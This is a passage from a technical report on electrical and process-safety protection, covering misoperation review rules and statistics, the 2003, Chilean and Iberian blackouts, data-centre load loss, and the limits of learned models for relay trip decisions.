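The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 already required companies to assess the cybersecurity risks to their safety systems, but many plants had older equipment and had not yet done so. After the attack, the controllers' manufacturer, Schneider Electric, issued security advice and tools to detect the malicious software. In 2022, Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority published mandatory controls for industrial control systems in general, in response to a wider threat than this one attack.

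Stricter access controls can slow legitimate work. If an engineer needs two approvals and a key from another building to correct a wrong trip limit, the plant runs with the wrong limit for longer. Companies can prepare an emergency procedure with fewer approvals, but it still has to identify who made the change, limit how long the change lasts and require a full review afterwards.

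## Reviewing every operation afterwards

Nobody approves a relay's trip when it happens, so the relay's owner has to account for it afterwards. In North America, NERC's standard PRC-004 requires owners to examine each trip on the main grid, decide whether it was a misoperation and, if so, correct the cause. Process plants also examine their trips and use them to check the assumptions behind the design.

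### Deciding whether a trip was correct

A review begins when protection opens a circuit breaker, or when an operator opens one by hand because protection failed to. The owner has 120 days to determine whether its equipment misoperated, as with remedial action schemes. Once it knows the cause of a misoperation, it has 60 days to write a corrective plan or explain why a correction is beyond its control or would not make the grid more reliable. It must also consider whether the same problem exists at its other sites.

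Suppose a relay trips a healthy line on 1 January. The owner has until 1 May to identify the misoperation. If it finds the cause on 1 May, the plan is due by 30 June, and the repair follows the timetable in the plan. If it can't find the cause, it must take at least one further investigative step every two full calendar quarters until it finds the cause or declares that it cannot.

The line may be back in service long before then. ReliabilityFirst warns that owners under pressure to restore power tend to re-energize equipment without checking it thoroughly, which can lead to a repeat misoperation. It recommends quickly arranging an outage for troubleshooting, even if the full correction takes longer.

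Owners assess all the protection on a line or transformer together. As with duplicate remedial action schemes, one relay's failure doesn't count as a misoperation if a second relay clears the fault on time. It is a misoperation if both relays fail and protection at the next substation has to clear the fault. Because a single relay's failure may not be counted, WECC advises owners to check both relays after every operation.

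Wind, solar and battery plants can also cut their output unexpectedly during a disturbance, often because of their electronic controls. Ndusorouwa describes PRC-030-1, a new standard for these plants, as somewhat analogous to PRC-004. In industry balloting, the first draft of PRC-030-1 received 21 per cent approval and the final draft 71 per cent. The standard took effect on 1 October 2026.

### Reconstructing a trip

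To judge a trip, engineers need to know what the relay measured, when it signalled and whether the breaker opened. A digital relay stores the currents, voltages and internal signals from around the time of a trip. Many substations also have a fault recorder, which captures the waveforms independently of the relay, and a log of when each breaker changed position. Synchrophasor units time their measurements by satellite so engineers can compare distant parts of the grid.

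In the earlier example of two overcurrent relays, someone entered an upstream time multiplier of 0.05 instead of 0.14. After a 4,000-ampere fault, the records show the same current flowing through both relays, so the fault was beyond the downstream one. They also show that the upstream relay tripped after 0.21 seconds instead of the 0.60 seconds its approved settings called for, so the engineer can trace the early trip to the wrong multiplier. Without a shared clock, the engineer could not reliably put the two relays' records in order.

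Electromechanical relays keep no such records. A fault recorder may also miss a needless trip, because it often starts only when it detects a fault. WECC recommends installing fault recorders where there are many electromechanical relays, and setting the recorders to start whenever a breaker operates.

### Peer review and audits

Owners report their misoperations to NERC every quarter. Committees of protection engineers then review the reports for their region. In the West, they meet in closed session and flag incorrect or unclear entries for correction, as Hanson explains in *PCS Misoperations Report* (2025). ReliabilityFirst's reviewers also present instructive cases to one another.

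The reviewers depend on what owners tell them. ReliabilityFirst reports that owners often choose not to correct an entry, or forget to update it after finding the cause. In WECC's 2024 data, more than half of the reports on communication failures omitted the type of link, an optional field.

Compliance auditors from NERC's regional bodies check whether owners met the deadlines and kept dated evidence of their reviews. A misoperation does not itself violate PRC-004, but failing to identify or correct one does. This gives owners less reason to hide misoperations, although reporting one still commits them to an investigation.

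### How often protection misoperates

The misoperation rate is the number of misoperations divided by the total number of operations. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) counts 1,085 misoperations in 19,370 operations across North America in 2024, a rate of 5.6 per cent. The count was the lowest in five years.

| Regional body | Operations, 2024 | Misoperations, 2024 | Rate, 2020 | Rate, 2024 |
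|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRO (Midwest) | 3,107 | 191 | 8.4% | 6.1% |
| NPCC (Northeast) | 1,559 | 191 | 7.4% | 12.3% |
| ReliabilityFirst | 1,843 | 134 | 10.9% | 7.3% |
| SERC (Southeast) | 5,703 | 250 | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| Texas RE | 2,460 | 106 | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| WECC | 4,698 | 213 | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| All | 19,370 | 1,085 | 6.4% | 5.6% |

ReliabilityFirst's own count, which is one lower than NERC's, fell from 277 misoperations in 2016 to 133 in 2024. The region's misoperation rate was above 11 per cent from 2016 to 2019, according to ReliabilityFirst's *2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities*. ReliabilityFirst believes its quarterly reviews helped, but owners were also replacing old protection designs during those years, and the counts can't separate the two effects.

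WECC reported a misoperation rate of 4.55 per cent for 2024, the lowest in five years. Misoperations rose from 196 to 214 that year, but total operations rose faster, so the rate fell. NERC found no statistically significant trend for the region.

The opposite happened in the Northeast, where a fall in operations made a real increase in misoperations look larger. If the region had had as many operations as in 2023, its misoperation rate for 2024 would have been 10.9 per cent instead of 12.3. NERC attributes the fall in operations to causes such as milder conditions and better control of vegetation. Flooding, repeat misoperations on equipment still awaiting correction, and a change in how one company reported cases contributed to the increase in misoperations.

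Regional rates for 2025 are mixed. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* gives 4.3 per cent for the last quarter. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* projects a rate for the Midwest similar to that of 2024. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* reports a rise to 6.0 per cent, which it describes as still below NERC's overall rate. If both figures cover 2025, the continental rate must have risen above 6 per cent that year, but Texas RE may be comparing its rate with an average over several years.

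### Why relays misoperate

WECC's report breaks down the western cases by cause:

| Cause | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect settings | 55 | 88 |
| Relay failures | 42 | 30 |
| Errors left behind after work on site | 13 | 17 |
| Faulty current or voltage inputs | 14 | 17 |
| Communication failures | 19 | 16 |
| Unknown | 16 | 12 |
| Other known causes | 9 | 11 |
| Design errors | 7 | 10 |
| Faults in battery supply or trip wiring | 13 | 7 |
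| Logic errors | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 196 | 214 |

Cases caused by incorrect settings rose by 60 per cent and made up 41 per cent of the 2024 total. Settings, logic and design errors together rose by 48.6 per cent, from 70 to 104. WECC suggests that unfamiliar new relays and the loss of experienced staff may explain the increase, but it tested neither explanation.

WECC attributes 57 per cent of the 2024 cases to human error and 32 per cent to component failures. The component failures include 24 cases involving faulty inputs, battery supplies or trip wiring. Ten of these came from wiring or connection problems and five from wrong settings or misapplied relays. If people caused all fifteen, the human error share would rise to about 64 per cent. WECC believes that better commissioning or maintenance could have caught many of the wiring problems.

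Human error accounts for a smaller share elsewhere. NERC puts it at 43 per cent across North America in 2024, and ReliabilityFirst at 39 per cent in its region over five years. Incorrect settings are the largest or second-largest single cause in all these figures, so owners can prevent many misoperations without buying more reliable relays.

### What the rate leaves out

The misoperation rate is a share of operations, so it leaves out relays that correctly do nothing. Suppose a fault on one line raises the current through 20 relays. One trips the faulty line and the other 19 correctly don't trip, which counts as one correct operation. If one of the 19 had also tripped a healthy line, half of the operations would have been misoperations, even though 19 of the 20 relays had responded correctly. A rate of 5 per cent therefore doesn't mean that a relay has a 5 per cent chance of acting wrongly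 in the next fault.

The counting rules also make needless trips more visible than missed ones. If a line has two relays, a needless trip by either is a misoperation, but a failure to trip counts only if the fault is cleared late or not at all. Of the 104 western cases involving settings, logic or design, 95 were needless trips, 4 were failures to trip and 5 were slow trips. WECC interprets this as a sign that engineers favour dependability over security. That may well be true, but some of the imbalance probably comes from the way owners count misoperations.

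*NERC MISOPS*, a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, likewise found that needless trips were by far the most common kind of misoperation. Owners don't report needless trips that happen while staff are still working on the equipment, so the true number is higher.

Another measure divides the number of misoperations by the amount of equipment. In the west in 2024, there were 4.9 misoperations for every 100 lines, transformers and other major elements at 300 to 399 kilovolts, and 2.8 for every 100 at 100 to 199 kilovolts. The amount of equipment does not depend on how many faults the weather caused, but relays still have more chances to misoperate when there are more faults.

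### Measuring severity

The rate counts a needless trip of a small capacitor the same as a failure to disconnect a burning transformer. In 2024 NERC introduced an impact score to distinguish such cases. It adds weighted values for the voltage, the type of equipment, the cause and the kind of misoperation. The score runs from 0.3034 for the least serious combination to 1.0 for the most serious.

In the west, the average score from 2020 to 2024 was 0.61. The highest score was 0.87, for a slow trip, caused by an incorrect setting, during a fault on a 345-kilovolt transformer breaker. The lowest was 0.44, for a slow trip of a 115-kilovolt capacitor when there was no fault. The 2024 failure to trip a generator in the ReliabilityFirst region scored 0.94.

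The score estimates how serious a type of misoperation could be, not the effect of each one. Two needless trips with the same voltage, equipment and cause receive the same score even if one happened when the grid was lightly loaded and the other when it was close to overload. WECC acknowledges that the method relies on generalizations, such as that losing 500-kilovolt equipment is worse than losing 230-kilovolt equipment.

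In its separate analysis of major disturbances, NERC found that misoperations were involved in 34 of the 60 transmission events it examined for 2024, compared with 46 of 70 the year before. These figures show that misoperations often accompany serious events, but not how many of the events would have been minor without them. NERC also planned a yearly report, first due by the end of 2026, in which protection engineers would study individual misoperations in depth instead of tracking rates.

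### When nobody finds the cause

An owner that doesn't know why a relay misoperated can't be confident of preventing a repeat. NERC therefore gives a misoperation a higher impact score when its cause is unknown. WECC recorded 12 misoperations of unknown cause in 2024, or 5.6 per cent of the total, down from 16 in 2023. At least half involved electromechanical relays, which keep no records. Most of the unexplained cases since 2020 were trips with no fault on the grid, when recorders often don't start.

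In Texas, by contrast, unexplained cases increased in 2025 and made up 17 per cent of misoperations. Some of these may still be explained, because owners also use the category while an investigation is under way. Texas RE reports that owners had completed or begun corrective action for about 70 per cent of that year's misoperations.

The category probably understates how much remains unexplained. WECC found that many reports of relay failures did not identify what had failed inside the relay, and that owners had often simply replaced the relay. If the failed relay had a flaw common to its model, the owner's other relays of that model still have it. WECC urges owners to ask the manufacturer to help find the cause.

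### Comparing a plant with its design

Plants have a broader review, called a functional safety assessment. IEC 61511 requires a team to judge whether the safety instrumented systems provide the protection that the hazard study called for. The team must include at least one senior, competent person from outside the design project. It does this assessment before the plant first handles hazardous materials, and again during operation and after modifications. The company also needs audits of whether staff follow the procedures. The auditors at Buncefield had not checked whether staff did so.

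Under PRC-004, the review normally ends once the owner finds that a trip was correct. In an industrial plant, even a correct trip means that the ordinary controls failed to keep the process within its limits. IEC 61511 therefore requires the company to compare how often its safety functions have to act with the frequency the designers assumed.

In the reaction vessel example with only 40 seconds for the operator to respond, the designers assumed one cooling failure every ten years. Suppose the trip has to act three times in the first three years, and works correctly each time. If the assumption were right, the chance of three or more such failures in that period would be about 1 in 280, so the true rate is probably much higher. If it is once a year, with a relief valve that fails 1 time in 100 and a trip whose PFD is 0.0022, the expected frequency of a burst vessel is:

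1 × 0.01 × 0.0022 = 0.000022 a year

That is more than four times the tolerable frequency of 0.000005. The company could make the cooling more reliable, or improve the trip until its PFD is no more than 0.0005, which would require SIL 3. A single cooling failure in the three years would have been weak evidence against the designers' assumption, which gives a 26 per cent chance of at least one.

The company must make a similar comparison for equipment failures. Suppose a plant has 50 shutdown valves, and its designers assumed each would have three hidden dangerous failures per million hours. Staff should find one or two failures a year in proof tests. If they find five, the observed rate is about 11 per million hours, close to the rate in the Norwegian offshore records. The company would have to recalculate the PFD of the affected functions, and might have to test the valves more often or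 replace them.

These comparisons depend on staff recording every failure, including those that cause no harm. The Buncefield gauge stuck at a rate of about 50 times a year, whereas one British depot later assumed 0.2 failures a year for a level instrument. Because supervisors did not log every failure, the records would have shown only part of that gap.

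## When automatic trips spread a failure

A review of each trip in a blackout can find that most of the relays worked as intended. Each relay responded to a danger to its own equipment, but together the trips cut off a whole country. Other blackouts begin with a relay that trips when there is no danger. An owner can repair a faulty relay, but if all the relays work, engineers have to coordinate their settings differently. The Chilean and Iberian blackouts of 2025 involved both problems.

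### A trip without a fault in Chile

On 25 February 2025, a double 500-kilovolt line was carrying about 1,800 megawatts south from northern Chile. At 15:15:41, differential relays opened both circuits, although neither the line nor any other major equipment on the grid had a fault, according to the national grid coordinator's failure study, *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025).

Each circuit had two sets of differential relays. The differential function in the first set was inactive because its main communication module had failed, and the second set was working over a backup link. According to the line's owner, Interchile, the first set tripped while the relays were resynchronizing during an attempt to restore the failed link. The second set could not block this false trip.

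Automatic reclosing could not undo the trip. One end of one circuit closed again after 1.3 seconds, but the other end was still open. Meanwhile the power had shifted to parallel 220-kilovolt lines, where it swung so widely that relays tripped those lines too. The grid split into a northern part with too much generation and a southern part with too little. The south collapsed about five seconds after the split and the north after about four minutes, leaving the whole national demand of 11,066 megawatts without supply.

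AméricaEconomía's *ISA InterChile caused a mega-outage with an uninformed maneuver* (2025) reports that the coordinator blamed Interchile, telling Chile's electricity regulator that staff had worked on the protection without the required permit and without informing the national dispatch centre. Interchile had notified the coordinator of the failed module at 13:35 and said that the backup link was fully operational. The coordinator therefore knew that part of the protection was out of service but, by its own account, was not told that anyone was about to put it back into service.

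Interchile called the trip "unexpected and unforeseen" and said in March 2025 that it was still investigating the cause. It also declared that it had done no maintenance on the line's protection or communications in the previous 24 months, though it may not have counted that afternoon's repair. The coordinator was defending its own decision to keep the line heavily loaded after 13:35 when it argued that the duplicate protection justified normal operation.

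The false trip did not have to black out the country. According to the coordinator's later findings, which Velar (2025) presented in *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025*, the grid could withstand the loss of any single component, but the relays had removed two circuits at once. The resulting split cut off about 2,100 megawatts flowing south. Another 1,450 megawatts of generation in the south then tripped too early, increasing the shortfall by about two-thirds.

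Load shedding also partly failed, which Velar attributes to small generators on local networks. For example, if relays disconnect a district that uses 100 megawatts while its solar panels produce 60, the load on the grid falls by only 40. The southern frequency steadied briefly at 48.5 hertz, then fell to 47.5, the level at which Chile's grid code lets generators disconnect. More generators disconnected, and the south lost power.

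In the coordinator's simulation, the southern grid stayed stable when all its protection worked correctly. Chilean universities also found in simulations that the blackout could have been avoided if generators had followed the grid code and load shedding had worked. The false trip started the emergency, but poor settings elsewhere helped turn it into a national blackout.

The coordinator's two accounts give different causes for the failure in the north. The March study attributes it to high voltage, which disconnected one plant after another, while the October presentation attributes it to low frequency. Both may be right, because frequency falls when enough plants trip on high voltage.

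The coordinator told plant owners to correct the settings that had caused early trips. It also ordered changes to make the duplicate parts of the communication scheme more independent of each other.

### Heavy load and the 2003 blackout

A relay can also disconnect a healthy line even when its measurements are accurate. This happened on 14 August 2003, when about 50 million people in Ontario and eight US states lost power. The US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force traced the start of the blackout to northern Ohio.

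Between 15:05 and 15:41, three 345-kilovolt lines there sagged into trees and tripped, although none was carrying more than its rated load. Those trips were correct, because contact with a tree is a real fault. The power moved to other lines, and the voltage in the area fell as their loading rose. Operators at the local utility, FirstEnergy, did not recognize the danger because their alarm software had stopped working.

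At 16:05:57 a distance relay disconnected another 345-kilovolt line, Sammis–Star, which had no fault. The high current and low voltage had brought the apparent impedance within the relay's zone 3, its backup zone. Losing Sammis–Star overloaded other lines, and similar relays tripped several of them. The cascade ended about seven minutes later, after more than 500 generating units had shut down.

On an overloaded grid, these backup zones disconnected lines that operators needed and that could have carried the extra load a little longer. Operators usually have minutes to relieve an overloaded line before it overheats.

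NERC's standard PRC-023, which FERC approved in 2010, is meant to give them that time. Under its main criterion, a relay must not trip a line at currents up to 150 per cent of the line's highest seasonal rating, which is normally the current the line can carry for about four hours. The relay must meet this limit with the voltage at 85 per cent of normal and the current lagging the voltage by 30 degrees.

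Suppose the 230-kilovolt line in the earlier example has a four-hour rating of 1,000 amperes. Its normal voltage to ground is 133 kilovolts, so the lowest impedance that the relay must tolerate as load is:

(0.85 × 133,000) ÷ (1.5 × 1,000) = 75 ohms

Zone 3 had to reach 88 ohms to cover the far end of the next line, so a relay that checked only the size of the impedance would break the rule. The engineer can reshape the zone to exclude load, or shorten its reach and find other backup. The standard also has alternative criteria for particular kinds of line.

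### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) summarizes the final report by a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators. The panel attributed the blackout to many interacting causes and described it as the first of its kind. Overloaded lines had spread the failure in 2003, but in Spain rising voltage spread it by making generators disconnect.

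Generators affect voltage partly through reactive power, which does no useful work but sustains the electric and magnetic fields in AC equipment. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage near a plant, and supplying it raises the voltage. Most Spanish wind and solar plants operated at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed proportional to their output regardless of the voltage. When a plant that was absorbing reactive power reduced its output, it also absorbed less, and the voltage rose.

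Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate the size of this effect in *The Iberian Blackout*. In the 48 seconds after 12:32:00, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. At a power factor of 0.98, this would remove about 100 megavars of reactive power absorption.

A transformer near Granada then tripped on high voltage and disconnected plants that had been absorbing 165 megavars. The trip instantly removed more absorption than the plants' reduced output had removed in 48 seconds. It protected the transformer but raised the voltage for every plant nearby.

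The times below come from ENTSO-E's briefing on the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), and Power Magazine's trade-press account, *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The time of the final collapse comes from Digital Substation, another trade publication.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation trips near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW trips near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 928 MW trips across five provinces |
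| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The AC lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The DC link to France, the last connection, trips |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

### Which generator trips were wrong

The 400-kilovolt side of the Granada transformer was at 417.9 kilovolts just before the trip, below even the 420-kilovolt limit that most of Europe uses. Many Spanish renewable plants connect through shared collector substations, where the relays may measure the voltage on the other side of a transformer. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US research institute EPRI, explains that fast changes at 400 kilovolts produced excessive voltage on the 220-kilovolt side. Grid operators could therefore see an acceptable voltage while relays a short distance away were about to trip.

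Some of the trips broke the rules. The panel found that some plants had overvoltage limits below the required level and others tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Digital Substation reports at least ten non-compliant trips. These relays may well have acted as their owners had set them.

A plant could also make the cascade worse while following the rules. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, but generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service. A compliant plant could therefore disconnect at a voltage the grid was allowed to reach.

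For many other trips, nobody knows which explanation applies. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that the panel could not establish the cause of most of the trips in one group. Some plant owners had no fault recordings to give the investigators, according to the passages quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026). Many events also happened moments apart, and the recorders' clocks did not always agree closely enough to show which came first.

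### Causes other than generator trips

The voltage was hard to control even before the first large trip. In the half hour before the blackout, power oscillated across the grid twice. Operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which left the lines more lightly loaded. A lightly loaded line can supply more reactive power than it consumes, so these steps also raised the voltage.

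Several large conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Spain could also have used more shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, but staff had to switch them by hand. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some of the rest during the oscillations, when the voltage was low, and had no time to reconnect it.

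Thousands of small solar installations made the problem worse. According to Power Magazine, data from two inverter manufacturers show that rooftop systems tripped as the voltage on the main grid rose. Each installation produced less than a megawatt, and grid operators could not monitor or control most of them.

The companies involved emphasized different causes. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, called for a review of overvoltage settings to prevent more incorrect disconnections by generators. EPRI, under contract to the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, stressed Spain's weak voltage control and Red Eléctrica's switching decisions. EPRI based its review on the panel's earlier factual report and data from Iberdrola, and did not assign blame.

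The final report supports part of each account, but its central finding concerns voltage control. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes the final report's conclusion that the "key phenomenon" was ineffective voltage control. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning generators to changes in speed, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe.

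Load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. It responds to low frequency, while the Iberian cascade began with high voltage. Disconnecting customers helps restore frequency, but it also reduces the load on the lines and can raise the voltage further. Power Magazine reports that the panel wants new defence plans that also respond to rapid changes in voltage.

### Data centres that left together

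Large customers can cause the same kind of imbalance by disconnecting all at once. After a line fault in the eastern United States on 10 July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand moved to backup power. The grid's relays had cleared every fault correctly, and the utility had not disconnected any of these customers.

NERC traced most of the loss to a scheme inside the data centres that counts voltage dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, the scheme switches the building to its own supply until someone reconnects it to the grid by hand. Automatic reclosers tried several times to restore the line, and each attempt made while the fault remained caused another dip. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of load then disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours.

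NERC recorded six dips in 82 seconds, but never more than four within any one minute. A scheme set to act after five dips in a minute would not have done so, though some equipment might still have switched over for other reasons. An engineer who knew the line's reclosing sequence could have coordinated the count with it.

The event in Virginia on 22 July 2026 was larger and had a second stage. PJM, the regional grid operator, reports that an initial group of data centres using 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power, which raised the grid's voltage. The high voltage then caused other data centres, using 1,099 megawatts, to switch as well. Together these figures exceed the overall drop in demand of about 3,800 megawatts. Operators brought generation back into balance within nine minutes.

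An official at PJM said that the data centres were too sensitive and had disconnected too early, but an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services argues in *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Power Magazine) that no individual setting was wrong. For a single building, switching to batteries costs almost nothing, while a failed rack of computers is expensive, so its designer has good reason to choose a sensitive setting. The problem arose because companies copied similar designs from site to site, and many buildings switched at once.

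Both views support largely the same remedy. The Amazon engineer wants data-centre owners to coordinate their settings with the grid, abandon schemes that keep a building disconnected for hours, and return their load gradually. He also asks utilities to publish their reclosing sequences. He concedes that some existing equipment cannot ride through a severe dip and that replacing it may take years.

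Data centres are not yet subject to NERC's reliability standards. On 16 July 2026, six days before the Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of standards for them by the end of the year. PJM expects rules on riding through disturbances to follow in 2027. Texas's own rule took effect on 1 August 2026.

### Why safe devices can make an unsafe grid

A relay that protects one piece of equipment responds to conditions at that point. Its setting does not reflect how a trip will affect neighbouring equipment unless an engineer has studied the effect. In Spain, disconnecting could protect a plant from dangerous voltage, but the plant then stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at the next plant.

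Suppose three plants trip at 435, 437 and 439 kilovolts, and each trip raises the grid voltage by 3 kilovolts. The grid is at 434 kilovolts when a disturbance adds 1 kilovolt. The first plant trips, and the voltage rises to 438, which trips the second. The voltage then reaches 441, which trips the third. Each relay has protected its own plant, but a 1-kilovolt disturbance has disconnected all three.

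The plants had different trip settings, which kept them from tripping together but did not keep them connected. Staggered settings suit load shedding, where each step reduces the shortfall. When each trip adds to the problem, staggering only determines the order in which the plants disconnect. If the three limits were 440, 442 and 444 kilovolts, the same disturbance would trip none of the plants.

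The data centres in 2024 differed because most of them responded to the same event. Varying their settings could have kept some on the grid, and raising the count that triggered disconnection could have kept more. In both examples, someone has to compare settings across many owners, which no single owner can do.

Albustami and Taha propose a way to do this while the grid is running. For each possible trip, output change or switching action, their program calculates the voltage at the other overvoltage relays and predicts which will trip next. In simulations on four standard test grids and a larger one built to reproduce the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that caused a second trip before controls could respond. It would need data on real relays, including their settings, and much of that was missing in Spain. Where a plant has too little data, the program can only mark that it can't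 be called safe.

Small trips also give warning before a large one. EPRI found that overvoltage protection had often disconnected generation and demand in Spain during otherwise normal operation. Each trip may have looked like a local problem. The expert panel now recommends checking every unexpected generator trip, so that engineers can find unsuitable settings before many plants trip at once.

### How much time operators had

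| Event | Interval | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2003 | First major line lost to a tree until the Sammis–Star trip | About 1 hour |
| North America, 2003 | Sammis–Star trip until the cascade ended | About 7 minutes |
| Northern Chile, 2025 | Split in the grid until collapse | About 4 minutes |
| Southern Chile, 2025 | Split in the grid until collapse | About 5 seconds |
| Spain, 2025 | Granada trip until complete blackout | 32 seconds |
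| US data centres, 2024 | First voltage dip until most of the load left | 16 seconds |

Operators in Ohio had time to act before the cascade took hold, but without working alarms they did not know they needed to. Operators in Spain knew the grid was unsettled but had too little time to act in the final minute. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, when only equipment that adjusts reactive power automatically could have limited the rise in voltage.

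Slower failures give people more time to act. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes a broken wire that tripped a 400-kilovolt line, followed by an unexpected loss of generation. Overloads began to grow a couple of minutes after the line was lost, which is enough time for a prepared action but hardly enough to diagnose an unfamiliar problem.

Early human action can also do harm, because operators who have time to act may not know how their actions will affect the rest of the system. EPRI reports that Spanish operators made more than a hundred manual switching changes affecting voltage on the morning of the blackout, and warns that so many changes can make a grid harder to understand. Some of the steps that reduced the oscillations also raised the voltage.

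### What the trips prevented

The same relays that spread a failure can also contain it. When Spain and Portugal fell out of step with Europe in 2025, protection opened the AC lines to France. The rest of Europe had no significant trouble apart from a brief disturbance in a small part of south-western France. The peninsula also separated from the continental grid for about an hour in July 2021. Some customers lost power but the grid suffered no major damage, according to the *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators.

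Trips also save equipment that operators need to restore supply. Portugal's grid was fully back about twelve hours after the 2025 blackout, and Spain's after about sixteen. Chile restored 90 per cent of its regulated customers' demand in nine hours. Replacing a large transformer can take more than a year, so these recoveries would have been far slower if relays had left equipment connected until it burned.

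Nobody has a reliable count of the blackouts that protection prevents. NERC's figures for North America in 2024 imply about 18,300 correct operations, but most of the faults involved might have stayed local even if the first relay had failed, because backup protection would have cleared them. Correct operations can also do harm, as in Ohio, where relays correctly disconnected the sagging lines and those trips helped to bring on the blackout.

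To estimate what a trip prevented, engineers would have to simulate the same event without it. They ran a similar simulation after the 2004 Phoenix fault, when a relay had failed and they could compare the results with measurements. After a successful trip, there are no measurements of what would have happened without it. The estimate also depends on how thousands of other devices would have responded, and the model may lack some of their settings. Chile's early generator trips and Spain's missing fault records show how uncertain those responses can be.

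Large blackouts are easier to count than the faults that protection clears. UKERC cites an average of one or two major power outages somewhere in the world each year. Investigators spend months reconstructing each one, while a fault cleared in 50 milliseconds may leave only a short log entry. Judging protection only by blackouts would make it look more dangerous than it is, and could lead engineers to loosen settings too far. A generator that stays connected at a higher voltage may keep the grid running, but its insulation has to withstand that voltage. The Iberian panel therefore asked for correct limits and suitable delays, and left the plants' overvoltage protection in place.

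## Whether a learned model may make the trip decision

All the protection described so far follows rules that engineers wrote. Machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) behind most current AI systems, produces rules from examples. A learned model is a program whose internal numbers, from a few dozen to many billions of them, have been adjusted until its outputs match the examples, such as recordings of faults and harmless disturbances.

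*Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection and Control* (2023), a report by a working group of IEEE's relaying committee (PSRC), describes two applications already in use and many more in research. It advises against replacing a proven method without a clear justification, even if that method occasionally fails.

### What a learned model could add

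An ordinary relay already sorts measurements into faults and everything else. It does this well when fault measurements are very different from normal ones, but poorly when the two overlap, as with a weak fault through a tree branch.

An arcing fault adds rapid, irregular variations to the current. Engineers have no simple formula relating these variations to the fault's position or severity, so they can't easily write a rule for them. PSRC considers this a promising use for a model, which could find a pattern in many recorded examples.

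A model might also warn of instability from causes that nobody listed in advance. A typical remedial action scheme responds only to the line losses its designers chose. Researchers have trained models to predict from voltages and generator measurements whether a grid is about to lose stability, whatever the cause, and have tested them on a standard simulated grid.

Another hope is that learned models could let relays adapt their settings as the grid changes, instead of keeping the same ones for years until the next coordination study. Adaptation doesn't necessarily require learning, since the Jim Bridger scheme already adjusts its arming levels using tables that engineers prepared.

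The working group also asks why a model should do better than a relay that receives the same measurements. If a fault and a heavy load produce identical readings, training cannot teach a model to tell them apart. A model can help only if the readings differ in a way that the relay's rule ignores.

### What engineers would give up

An engineer can read a distance relay's setting, compare it with the coordination study and test it. If zone 1 should end at 85 kilometres, a technician simulates one fault just inside that distance and another just outside. A learned model also has a boundary between tripping and not tripping, but that boundary depends on all its inputs together and results from training rather than an engineer's choice.

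Suppose a model uses ten measurements, and testers try each one at five values. The number of combinations is:

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

At one second each, the tests would take 113 days and still leave out everything between the chosen values. According to PSRC, engineers already run thousands of cases to test a conventional relay, and a learned one would need many more.

Mistakes in a learned model are also harder to correct. An engineer who finds a wrong time multiplier in a relay can restore the approved one. To correct a learned model, the engineer may have to add examples and retrain it, which can change its response to faults it used to handle correctly. The new version then needs the full set of tests.

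These objections are weaker for small models. A trained model whose parameters stay fixed can always give the same output for the same input, and a neural network with nine neurons is far easier to examine than one with billions of parameters.

### Learning from rare faults

A model needs examples of the faults it must recognize, but high-voltage lines seldom have faults. PSRC cites about 2,000 faults in a year on 620,000 kilometres of line in China, or one a year for every 310 kilometres. At that rate, a 100-kilometre line would have one about every three years. So few faults could not cover every combination of position, type, resistance and grid conditions, so developers have to find examples elsewhere.

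| Source of examples | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Faults on the same line | Real, and from the right equipment | Far too few |
| Faults on other lines | Real, and somewhat more numerous | May not resemble faults on this line |
| Simulated faults | As many as the developer wants | May differ from real faults |

The working group describes a research project that trained a model on 3,495 simulated events of seven types. The project had 81 real events for testing, which covered only two of those types.

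Proving that a model is reliable takes more data than training it. Testers need roughly 3,000 faults to show that a program fails on fewer than one in 1,000. One 100-kilometre line would take more than 9,000 years to produce that many. The whole Chinese network would produce them in 18 months, but the result would describe an average line, and the model might do worse on an unusual one.

Earthquake detectors can learn from many more real recordings, because seismometers pick up small earthquakes all the time. Very large earthquakes are rare, so a learned model could underestimate them, as the Shinkansen's P-wave method did in 2011. A fixed acceleration limit would therefore still be a useful backup.

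### One wrong decision in a thousand

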